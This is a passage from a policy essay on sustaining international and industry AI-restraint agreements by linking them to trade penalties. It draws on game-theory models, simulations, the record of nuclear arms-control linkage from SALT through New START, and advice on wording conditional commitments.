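This test is easier to pass. With an AI temptation of 15, the two governments in the table failed because 18 is more than 16.3. If the chance to cheat on AI never coincided with the chance to cheat on trade, and 2 and 5 were the average gains per period, they would pass because 15 is less than 16.3. But a government planning to break an AI agreement can often choose when to do it, so the sum is the safer test.

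The same theory implies, uncomfortably, that a team's members may back each other up in danger (a good game) because they also profit from covering for each other (a bad game). In a numerical example from Bendor and colleagues, δ is 0.6, cooperation is worth 1 to each player whenever a game arrives, and the temptation to defect is 1 in the good game and 0.5 in the bad one. If a team does only work with good games, which arrive in half of all periods, its future gains from cooperating are 0.75, less than the temptation of 1, so cooperation fails. If it spends two thirds of its time on other work, where bad games arrive in three quarters of periods, the future gains rise to exactly 1, which matches the temptation in the good game, and the team cooperates in both games.

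An organisation can get the good cooperation without the bad by breaking up teams at random. This lowers the effective δ, and the organisation can lower it until cooperation lasts only in the good game. Bendor and colleagues show that this works only if players are less tempted to defect in the good game than in the bad one, cooperation in the good game would last by itself, and the good game offers enough expected gain compared with the bad one. Otherwise the organisation has to accept both kinds of cooperation or have neither.

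AI restraint would often fail these conditions, since people look for a link when restraint doesn't last by itself. Anyone who sustains it through cooperation in another domain then has to accept the drawbacks of that cooperation. Suppose a safety agreement among AI companies lasted only because they also had a tacit truce on prices. Customers would pay higher prices, and a competition authority that ended the truce would also weaken the safety agreement. Governments might have to stay silent about some other abuse, because a protest would put their relationship at risk.

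### Players who learn to link

All these results concern what parties could sustain if they reasoned well. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, instead simulated players who learn by trial and imitation. Two players repeatedly play two games at once. In each round, a player can give up 1 point to give the other 5 points in one game, and 1 point to give the other 3 in the second game. Each player's choice depends on what the other did in the previous round. Players in the unlinked version respond only to what happened in the same game, while those in the linked version can respond to what happened in both.

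The simulated population had 50 members, who all began by refusing to cooperate. From time to time a member tried a random strategy or copied another member, most often a more successful one. Over 1,000 runs, linking the games raised average cooperation from 74.1% to 87.2% in the more valuable game and from 37.5% to 64.4% in the less valuable one. Linked players typically became less cooperative in both games after the other player had defected in either. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* reports a similar pattern among players on a network.

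These players care equally about all future rounds, so cooperation is possible in both games even without a link, but linking makes it easier to find and harder to displace. A player who defects in the less valuable game saves 1. The other player can deter this by withholding that game's benefit of 3 with a probability of at least one third, or the other game's benefit of 5 with a probability of at least one fifth. A player can therefore retaliate less often by doing so in the game where the rival has more to lose. Donahue and colleagues also found that it took about 1,000 randomly generated newcomers to displace a strategy that cooperated in both games without a link, and more than 18,000 with one.

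They then let players remember their own last move as well as the other player's. The most successful unlinked strategy needed the benefit to be at least twice the cost in every game. The linked version of that strategy needed only the total benefit to be at least twice the total cost, so a surplus in one game could again make up for a shortfall in another.

Linking did not help in a coordination game, where it slightly reduced cooperation that was already high. The trust dilemma is a game of this type. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, governments have less need for a trade penalty than for reasons to believe each other.

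Other simulations are further from the case of two rivals. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games*, placed about a million players on a grid, where they copied successful neighbours. When the games were separate, cooperation died out once a lone defector earned more than about 1.038 times the payoff from mutual cooperation. When players chose whom to copy in one game entirely by payoffs in the other, nearly everyone cooperated even if a lone defector earned twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. But the benefit vanished when players met at random instead of in fixed neighbourhoods. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Combined effect of incentives and coupling in multigames in two-layer networks*, connected two networks playing different games and also taxed defectors to reward poorer cooperators. At one level of tax, cooperation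 was highest when 20% of players could learn from the other network, and connecting more than half reduced it. Neither simulation involves a threat to retaliate in another domain, so neither is much evidence about two governments that know each other well.

### What a link costs

A linked penalty usually hurts the party that imposes it. In the example, a government that ends all trade cooperation gives up 5 per period over an AI agreement worth 2 per period to it, and its rival may doubt that it would. It rarely has to go that far. With an AI temptation of 6, a lasting trade penalty of x per period is enough if

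6 ≤ 2.33 × (2 + x),

so x need be only 0.57, or about 11% of the gain from trade. (A rival that also broke the trade agreement would still lose all of it.) If the penalty costs both governments about the same, the one that imposes it gives up 0.57 per period, which makes the threat easier to believe. Most of the trade cooperation also survives if the threat fails or the accusation turns out to be false.

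A penalty can benefit the party that imposes it. Spagnolo considers a case in which the injured firm takes the whole market until the cheat has sat out one period, and then both firms return to collusion. The injured firm therefore has no reason to forgive early. Linkage still helps in this case if managers value extra profit less as profits grow. Governments could copy this penalty by requiring one-sided trade concessions from the offender before normal trade resumes.

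Unless trade is worth far more to the rival than AI, a trade penalty has to add to retaliation in AI rather than replace it. Replacing retaliation would keep a breach from setting off a dangerous race, but in the example, even ending all trade cooperation would be too small a penalty. If the injured government kept holding back in AI, the offender would gain 6 in every period instead of only once. The trade penalty would have to be at least 6/0.7, or about 8.6, per period, and all of the trade cooperation is worth only 5.

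The people who control the second domain may also refuse to cooperate. Donahue and colleagues suggest that the unlinked version of their game may describe companies whose markets are each run by an independent unit. Governments have the same problem, since a trade ministry answers to exporters, who would bear the cost of a penalty and may see no benefit from AI restraint. Industries that want protection from imports may instead press for a finding that the rival broke the AI agreement. Nixon's administration had linked textiles to Okinawa, but it resisted pressure from inside and outside government to make similar links between trade and security with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea. A threat of linkage is therefore more believable if the head of government has decided in advance which penalty will follow and who will impose it.

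A rival can link domains too, and might answer a trade penalty by withholding critical minerals or ending cooperation on something unrelated. If that harms the first government more than AI restraint would benefit it, the threat of a penalty is much weaker. Before announcing a link, a party should therefore ask where it is most vulnerable and whether it would still impose the penalty after the rival retaliated there.

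A link that runs both ways creates a further danger, because a trade dispute can then end AI restraint. Suppose that each year the AI agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing for reasons of its own, and the trade agreement has a 20% chance of collapsing over a trade dispute. Without the link, the AI agreement has a 60% chance of surviving ten years. If each agreement ends when the other does, that chance falls to 6%.

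The remedy is a one-way link, in which a breach of the AI agreement would bring a trade penalty but a breach in trade would be answered only in trade. In the example, trade cooperation lasts without help from the AI agreement (3 against 11.7), so threatening to abandon AI restraint over a tariff would put that restraint at risk without adding anything trade needs.

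## Checking the choice against the record of arms control

Since 1969, American, Russian and Chinese leaders have all tied nuclear arms control to a rival's conduct on other issues. They mostly held back talks or a treaty to get something they wanted in another domain. The trade penalty described above instead uses trade to protect an agreement on restraint. The record is therefore better evidence of what happens to an agreement used as leverage than of what a trade penalty can achieve.

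### Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet Union

When Richard Nixon became US president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was pressing for talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, a collection of government documents, includes a letter about the talks from Nixon to his secretary of defence. Nixon wrote that the previous administration had tried to keep agreements with Moscow separate from conflicts elsewhere, and he thought this was wrong for the most important issues. He feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a safety valve while it exploited tension in other places, so he wanted the timing of the talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam.

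Nixon never said how much progress would be enough, so neither side could have checked whether there had been enough. Two days after the letter, his adviser Henry Kissinger told reporters that Nixon wanted enough political movement to show good faith, though not a final settlement. Later that month, Nixon told leaders of Congress that progress on political problems was not a condition of progress on arms.

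The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, during the Vietnam War. Kissinger recalls in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that in September 1970 Soviet forces were manning air defences along the Suez Canal, Syrian troops with Soviet arms invaded Jordan, and the Soviet Union was building a submarine base in Cuba. The talks continued, although linkage seemed to require halting them.

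One reason is that the White House wanted an agreement too. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, which draws on Nixon's secret recordings of his conversations, describes political pressure for a deal as opposition to the Vietnam War grew and support in Congress for defence spending weakened. The historian David Tal concludes that linkage failed mainly because it wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to limit strategic arms much more than the United States did.

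A narrower link worked better. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that limited only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Nixon and Kissinger refused to limit ABMs unless Moscow also stopped adding to its offensive missiles. According to Garrity and Mahan, Moscow accepted the basic terms in April 1971, and the two governments signed agreements on both kinds of missile, together known as SALT I, in May 1972. Moscow clearly wanted the ABM limits, and both agreements covered weapons that the negotiators could count. To keep this leverage, Nixon had to persuade a reluctant Congress to continue paying for the American ABM programme.

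Kissinger also tried to use a separate issue, the status of Berlin, to get arms control. He believed that Moscow was anxious for an agreement on Berlin, and he was ready to hold up those negotiations to get his way in SALT, even at the risk of bringing down the West German government. This is the nearest precedent for a trade penalty that protects an AI agreement, but it is a weak one, because Moscow had its own reasons to want SALT and nobody can tell how much the pressure over Berlin added.

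After SALT I, the link between arms control and Soviet conduct in the Third World rested on a vague statement of principles the two governments had agreed in 1972. Washington took the statement to rule out Soviet gains in Africa, but sought its own advantage in the Middle East by keeping Moscow out of the Egyptian–Israeli peace process. Negotiations on a second treaty, SALT II, continued after the Soviet Union intervened in Angola's civil war in the mid-1970s.

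Moscow then backed Ethiopia against Somalia in the Ogaden War of 1977–78. President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to delay SALT II until Soviet behaviour improved, while Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wanted to keep the treaty separate from Soviet behaviour elsewhere. Carter went on negotiating but warned that Soviet involvement in Africa would make the treaty harder to ratify. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in June 1979. Brzezinski believed that firmer and more consistent linkage would have restrained Moscow and could have saved SALT. No administration applied linkage consistently, so his claim was never tested. But a rival can expect a president who wants a treaty to be tempted to overlook a breach elsewhere.

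### Jackson–Vanik and the loss of the reward

Nixon and Kissinger planned to reward Soviet restraint and cooperation on foreign policy with most-favoured-nation status, which means the same tariffs that most other countries get. In 1974 Congress added its own condition with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which withheld normal tariffs from communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main purpose was to help Soviet Jews leave. Soviet leaders saw the amendment as interference in their internal affairs, and in January 1975 they called off the trade agreement.

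The commonly cited figures for Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, rounded here, do not follow the amendment closely.

| Year | Emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 400 | Before Nixon took office |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress was debating the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,000 | The amendment was in force |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II |
| 1986 | under 1,000 | The amendment was still in force |

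Kissinger argued that quiet diplomacy had achieved the rise in emigration up to 1973 and that Congress spoiled it. Supporters of the amendment can answer that emigration was high while the threat was pending, so the threat may have worked until Congress carried it out. Neither account explains why emigration reached a new peak in 1979 and then collapsed, although the same law was in force throughout. Overall relations improved and then worsened over those years, and emigration seems to have moved with them.

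The more important effect for linkage in arms control was that the White House lost control of the reward it was offering. Moscow could no longer get normal tariffs just by showing restraint abroad, because Congress now also wanted changes inside the Soviet Union. A government that plans to use trade to support an AI agreement faces the same danger if its legislature can add other demands, such as on human rights or farm exports.

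### SALT II after Afghanistan

SALT II was to limit each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers. In December 1979, six months after the signing, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980, Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration, stopped grain sales and banned technology transfers. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Approval had been in doubt even before the invasion, so Carter may have given up less than it seemed.

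Both sides nevertheless went on observing the limits until 1986. The war in Afghanistan had given neither government a reason to want more missiles pointed at it. President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This in-kind condition kept the limits in effect after linkage had blocked the treaty.

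### Russia suspends New START

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year and required both to exchange data regularly. By February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications about their weapons, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a law journal article. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and stopped in March 2020 only because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

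Russia then withdrew its cooperation in stages, each time giving broader grounds. In August 2022, when the United States announced an inspection, Russia exempted all its sites, citing travel and visa restrictions on its own inspectors. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission and gave poor relations as the reason. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms-control talks, as Bugos reports in *Russia Suspends New START* (2023).

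Accounts differ on how far this was an attempt to bargain. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko 2026) describes it as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. Putin said, according to the American newspaper The Republic, that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat. If he meant this, he was protecting secrets in wartime, and no promise about the treaty would have changed his mind.

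The United States rejected the condition and replied in kind. It withheld its own twice-yearly data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, and called these steps proportionate and reversible. They did not bring Russia back, so the case is not evidence that in-kind penalties work either. But they left room for Russia to return, and Washington even published its own totals voluntarily in May.

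Russia promised to stay within New START's limits and keep announcing missile launches, but the United States lost the means to check the number of warheads. Missiles and launchers can be counted fairly well by satellite, as the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) explains, but warhead counts become less certain without notifications and inspections. Under the treaty, the host had to declare how many warheads each missile at an inspected base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

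Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but judged that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security. Two countries with well over a thousand deployed warheads each can tolerate an error of that size. An AI agreement may leave less room for error, since a small secret advance could matter more than a few extra warheads.

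The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. They therefore needed a successor by February 2026 but never negotiated one. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally followed up, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026).

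New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded its missiles and bombers, but calls this highly unlikely.

Relations were by then improving in other ways. Hours after the treaty expired, the Pentagon announced that the United States and Russia would restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. RFE/RL reported that the Kremlin spoke of an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start negotiations soon. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new, modernised treaty rather than an extension, and American officials increasingly objected that a treaty with Russia alone ignored China's growing arsenal. The link to Ukraine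 had helped to prevent talks on a successor, but it was not the only reason the limits lapsed.

### China halts talks over Taiwan

In November 2023, China and the United States held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, announced that China would not discuss another round (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and other actions he did not specify. He said that for talks to resume, the United States had to respect China's "core interests" and create the conditions for dialogue.

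Washington announced approvals of arms packages for Taiwan worth about $1 billion between December 2023 and June 2024, according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). It did not accept China's condition linking nuclear talks to these sales. A State Department spokesman replied that tying the talks to Taiwan undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely.

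China may have decided to suspend the talks before it announced the suspension, and for reasons other than the one it gave. American officials had been complaining for weeks that Beijing was declining a new round. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. He adds that the November meeting disappointed both sides. A senior American official said the United States had learned nothing new from it.

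China also lost little by halting the talks. It has far fewer strategic weapons than the United States and was expanding its arsenal, so talks about limits mattered mainly to the United States. But one unproductive meeting gave Beijing very little leverage over a policy as important to Washington as arming Taiwan.

### The case for keeping issues apart

For decades, Washington and Moscow mostly tried to keep nuclear arms talks separate from their other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists calls this compartmentalised arms control and judges that it largely worked during the Cold War and just after it. The main reason for it is that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive, so both sides need limits on them even when relations are bad. In 2023 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Washington was ready to discuss strategic arms with Russia at any time, whatever else was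 happening between them.

Keeping inspections separate from other disputes also preserves information when it is most useful. Governments that distrust each other plan for the worst, and inspections give them a reason not to. If a dispute ends the inspections, each side can no longer check the other's weapons just as it becomes more afraid of them.

Critics answer that separating arms talks from other disputes can make it safer for a rival to behave badly. Kissinger argued in 1969 that about ten years of separate arms negotiations had brought some successes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that armaments and tension had grown substantially. He thought political conflicts, not the balance of arms, had caused the most dangerous crises. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, made a different complaint in 2023, saying that compartmentalisation let the Americans pick the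 issues that interested them and ignore those that mattered to Moscow.

Ryabkov's objection suggests that arms control stays separate from other disputes only if both sides keep it separate. The Biden administration kept New START apart from the war in Ukraine, but Russia linked them anyway. American governments have not always followed their own advice to keep the issues separate either. Nixon criticised President Lyndon Johnson's administration for insulating arms talks from other disputes, yet the strategic weapons talks that Johnson announced in July 1968 never took place because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August. A government can decide not to make its own AI restraint depend on Taiwan or tariffs, but it should still plan for a rival that does.

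### What the record can show

| Years | What a party held back | What it wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | SALT talks | Progress on Vietnam and the Middle East | Talks began with the Vietnam War unresolved |
| 1971 | Limits on ABMs | A freeze on Soviet offensive missiles | Moscow agreed |
| 1974–75 | Normal tariffs | Freer emigration | Moscow rejected the trade agreement |
| 1980 | Approval of SALT II | Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan | Troops stayed until 1989 |
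| 2023 | Inspections and data under New START | An end to US support for Ukraine | Washington refused |
| 2024 | Nuclear talks with the United States | An end to arms sales to Taiwan, among other things | Washington refused |

The clear success is the link between two kinds of strategic weapon. Most of the other links fail the pooled incentive test, because a government asked its rival to give up something much more important than what the government itself was withholding. The Soviet Union was not going to leave Afghanistan to get a treaty through the Senate, and the United States was not going to abandon Ukraine to get inspections.

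These cases cannot show that linkage never works. There are only a handful, and the governments involved often had several motives. Leaders also tend to try linkage when relations are already changing. Nixon and Kissinger did so as relations with Moscow began to thaw, and Putin did so a year into a war, so the thaw or the war could account for much of what followed. Nobody knows what would have happened without the link. Moscow might have intervened more often in Africa if it had not wanted SALT II.

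The record also overrepresents threats that failed. A threat that deters a rival never has to be carried out, and it may leave no trace outside private conversations. Carter's response to Afghanistan is on the list because the prospect of losing SALT II did not prevent the invasion. If the same prospect prevented some other intervention, historians would have trouble finding evidence of that.

It is safer to rely on what happened to the agreements themselves. Limits that both sides wanted proved durable. The superpowers observed the SALT II limits for years without a treaty in force, and Russia kept promising to respect the New START limits after it had stopped the inspections. Verification and negotiation were more fragile because one side could end them immediately with little harm to itself. This supports the one-way link, which keeps a trade dispute from ending AI restraint.

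### Signs that a link is failing

A link is at risk of failing when the party that set the condition keeps widening it. Within about six months, Russia's grounds grew from visas to the general state of relations and then to the war in Ukraine. A rival can sometimes fix a visa problem, but it cannot satisfy a demand to improve relations as a whole, and it will soon stop trying. If a condition has grown this way, the other side should ask for a written list of what would be enough. If the party that set the condition does not provide one, that suggests the condition has become an excuse.

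Another danger is leaving breaches unpunished. Washington continued arms talks through the crises of 1970 and the intervention in Angola, and by the time of the Ogaden War its own officials disagreed about whether the talks were linked to Soviet conduct elsewhere. A government that does not intend to act on a breach is better off dropping the link openly than letting its rival discover that the threats are empty.

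It also matters which side needs the agreement more. Nixon wanted an arms control success for domestic political reasons, which weakened any threat to walk away. A drafter can look for similar pressure on their own side, such as an approaching summit or election. Splits within a government matter just as much, because a rival that hears different conditions from the president and the legislature cannot know what it would get by complying.

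Finally, routine contact tends to stop before the parties abandon the limits. Under New START, inspections stopped first, then the commission's meetings, then the exchange of data, while Russia kept saying it would observe the limits. A cancelled inspection or missed meeting under an AI agreement should therefore be treated as a warning sign, even if both governments still say they are complying. The agreement could also require inspections and data exchanges to continue for a fixed period, such as six months, after either side announces a suspension. A party could still break that rule, but it could no longer present the loss of inspections as a side effect of another dispute.

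## Wording the announcement

A rival will respond to a conditional commitment only if it knows what the condition asks for and believes the speaker. Nixon's terms for arms talks in 1969 failed because they were too vague, and Washington's empty threats to hold up those talks failed because they weren't credible.

### What a rival can learn from a statement

Suppose a company says that it will pause if its competitors do, and a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is sincere. The competitor expects a sincere company to make this statement 90% of the time. It expects an insincere one, which means to keep building whatever happens, to make it 60% of the time because it is good publicity. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company is sincere is now

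(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

Suppose the company instead does something costly, such as opening its computing records to outside auditors before any competitor does. If 80% of sincere companies would do this and only 10% of insincere ones, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 89%.

Opening its records is better evidence of a company's sincerity than making the statement, even though fewer sincere companies do it. A sincere company is eight times as likely as an insincere one to open its records, but only 1.5 times as likely to make the statement. If a company does both, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that it is sincere rises to 92%. That increase matters in a case like Katzke and Futerman's, where a state must be more than 90% sure that its rival won't build. Repeating the statement adds little,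 since an insincere company that has made it once will readily make it again.

A competitor also learns from silence. By the same rule, its estimate for a company that makes no statement falls from 50% to 20%. Once such statements are customary, a company gains little by making one but loses a good deal by staying silent.

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a statement costly. They can sink costs by giving something up now, whatever happens later, as a company does when it abandons a half-finished training run. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to lose something later if they break their word, for instance by making a public promise that voters or shareholders will remember. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*,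 credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A pure sunk cost can show what the speaker wants now without changing what the speaker will want later.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands with public commitments that they would be punished at home for breaking. But this makes war more likely if a rival challenges them anyway. Similarly, an AI company that has publicly promised to resume work after any breach may have to do so over one it would rather overlook. Such promises may also be less binding than they seem, because studies of crises since 1945 have found that leaders' fear of punishment at home rarely mattered much.

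Cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, can still help when both sides want the same thing. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two players who almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but who would each arm if they expected the other to. A small chance that the other player always wants weapons can frighten both into arming. If that chance is small enough, exchanging messages can bring the probability of a race close to zero. A plain statement may therefore be worth making in a trust dilemma, but it is worth much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that plans to cheat also wants its rival to hold back.

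### Why an offer to link issues can look weak

*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) notes that linking issues can make a deal possible where there was none. Yet governments seldom propose such links in a crisis, and James Morrow's *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (1992) offers an explanation. In his model, two states dispute an issue and neither knows how willing the other is to fight over it. A state that is willing to fight has less need to trade the issue for another, so offering a trade suggests that a state is unwilling to fight. The other side then holds out for more. States that foresee this withhold offers that would have benefited both sides.

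An offer can fail because it makes the government look weak. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government offers looser chip controls in return for restraint on AI, and its rival would gain 2 by accepting. If the rival holds out instead, it gains 5 if the government gives way and loses 5 if the government stands firm. If the rival thinks these are equally likely, it gains nothing on average by holding out, so it should accept. But suppose that firm governments make such offers 20% of the time and weak ones 60%. The offer then lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that this government is firm from 50% to 25%. Holding out now gains the rival 2.5 on average, so it refuses.

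The order of offers therefore matters. A government should first take the safety steps that are worth taking alone and make an in-kind offer, while showing that it could manage without a deal. If it also wants a link, it does better to include the link in its opening terms, because adding it after the rival has refused something else looks like a retreat. The two governments can also propose their links on the same day, or a third country can propose them, so that neither has to ask first.

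Morrow's argument applies to concessions, such as the looser chip controls. It applies less to the one-way link, in which a breach of an AI agreement brings a trade penalty, because a government that threatens a penalty is not offering a concession. Its rival may still doubt that it would carry out the threat. The argument is also about crises, and an offer made during routine talks probably reveals less.

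### Four things that an announcement can leave vague

The hypothetical pledge "We will slow down if others act responsibly" does not specify what others must do. Acting responsibly might mean publishing safety tests or halting development, and a competitor willing to do one may be unwilling to do the other. A competitor that guesses wrong bears the disadvantages of restraint without getting a slowdown in return.

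In its pledge, the company doesn't say who will judge whether others have acted responsibly. By default the company will, so if it wants to carry on, it can always decide that they haven't. It also doesn't define "slow down", which could mean a week's delay or a year's, and it has not said whether it would speed up again if others stopped behaving well.

Finally, the announcement may leave unclear whether silence counts as compliance. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology for good. Each firm learns of the other's decision to stop only after a random delay, so a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped first loses ground and still faces the danger created by the other firm's work. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which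 neither firm ever stops.

Faster detection creates a different temptation, to wait for confirmation that the other firm has stopped before stopping. When firms also doubt each other's rationality, a moderate improvement in detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, because a firm loses less by waiting to see what the other does. Much faster detection restores that equilibrium. Two companies that each promise to stop after the other has stopped may therefore both continue. An announcement can avoid this by naming a date on which everyone stops and requiring each company to report by a fixed day, so that everyone knows how to interpret a missing report.

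### When vagueness helps

A vague announcement can make domestic politics easier. Ministers who disagree about how much to ask of a rival may be able to support the same wording, and a leader who has not promised a particular response can let a trivial breach pass without appearing to back down.

Vagueness also removes the exact line that a rival could go right up to. Suppose a rival gains 1 from each extra unit of computing power it uses and would lose 40 from a breach. If the speaker publishes a limit of 100 units, the rival uses all 100. If the rival knows only that the speaker will react somewhere between 80 and 100, with every point equally likely, each unit above 80 adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a breach. That is an expected loss of 2 per unit, more than the rival gains, so it stops at 80. But if it would lose only 15 from a breach, the expected loss would be 0.75 per unit,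 and the vagueness would not deter it.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) makes a formal case for ambiguity about weapons. In its model, a small power can secretly try to acquire advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. A big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack, a hawk, who wants to attack in any case, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

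Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage to the small power, or 6 if it is armed, and the chances that it faces a dove, an opportunist or a hawk are 50%, 40% and 10%. If inspectors reveal whether it is armed, opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed country, for an expected loss of 5, but only hawks attack an armed one, for an expected loss of 0.6. Weapons are then worth 4.4 to the small power. If nobody can tell whether it is armed, weapons reduce the damage from an attack but don't change the chance of one. If doubt deters half the opportunists, that chance is 30%, and weapons are worth only 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, so the small power has much less reason to acquire them.

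Whether the big power benefits from ambiguity depends on what weapons cost. If they are so expensive that the small power would stay unarmed even under inspection, ambiguity gives the big power nothing. If they are so cheap that the small power will almost certainly try to get them, an opportunistic leader of the big power would rather have inspections. In between, ambiguity can benefit every type of big-power leader. The drawback is that some leaders make mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who refused to remove all doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after it no longer had them, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because it believed he still had them.

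In the same model, the big power can send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. A tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, makes arming more likely. Both doves and hawks prefer to send a conciliatory message, hawks because they want their victim unarmed, so it reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough. A government that opens with a demand for full access to a rival's AI laboratories should expect some of the same reaction.

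The model supports vagueness about what a party has, which is different from vagueness about what it has promised. It also depends on a small power that arms mainly because it fears attack, whereas an AI company that hides its progress usually wants a commercial lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking a pacing arrangement. A company that promises only to pause "releases" can still build such a lead by continuing to develop internally.

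A drafter can therefore be vaguest about the response. A rival that wants to comply doesn't need to know exactly what would happen if it cheated, as long as it expects something bad enough. It does need to know what to do and how others will check that it has done it. Vagueness about the trigger makes sense only around the edge of a clear limit, as in the example with 80 and 100 units.

### Three announcements from other fields

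| | Kennedy, June 1963 | Bush, September 1991 | European Union, March 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons | Cut emissions by 30% by 2020 instead of 20% |
| Condition | Other states don't test there either | None, but a call on Moscow to do the same | Comparable cuts by other developed countries, adequate efforts by richer developing ones |
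| Who could judge | Any state able to detect a test | Mainly the state doing the withdrawing | The EU itself |
| If others did not follow | The United States could resume | A lost opportunity | The EU would stay at 20% |
| Meaning of silence | No test, no breach | Unclear | The offer stays open |
| Result | A treaty eight weeks later | A Soviet response in eight days | The EU never raised the target |

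President John F. Kennedy's announcement left very little room for interpretation. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, so neither side needed inspectors or had to interpret the other's silence. The United States also gave up little by making the promise, because it had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the previous year. The promise was not the only reason the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August, since Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow.

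Even so, the condition was weak because it covered "other states", so a third country could end the arrangement. The Soviet Union had promised in 1959 not to resume testing unless Western powers did, and when it resumed in 1961 it pointed to French tests. China tested a bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, which on a literal reading would have released the United States from Kennedy's promise if the treaty had not already replaced it. A company that makes its pause depend on "all other developers" takes the same risk.

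President George H. W. Bush attached no condition to most of the nuclear measures he announced in 1991. He ordered the withdrawal of ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons around the world and the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from ships, and he called on the Soviet Union to follow. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Neither side set up any verification. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments had reason to want these weapons in secure storage whatever the other did, and the end of the Warsaw Pact had left many of the American weapons without a purpose. The vague wording of the announcements therefore did little harm at first. It mattered later, when American officials complained that Russia had not kept all its promises and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the question.

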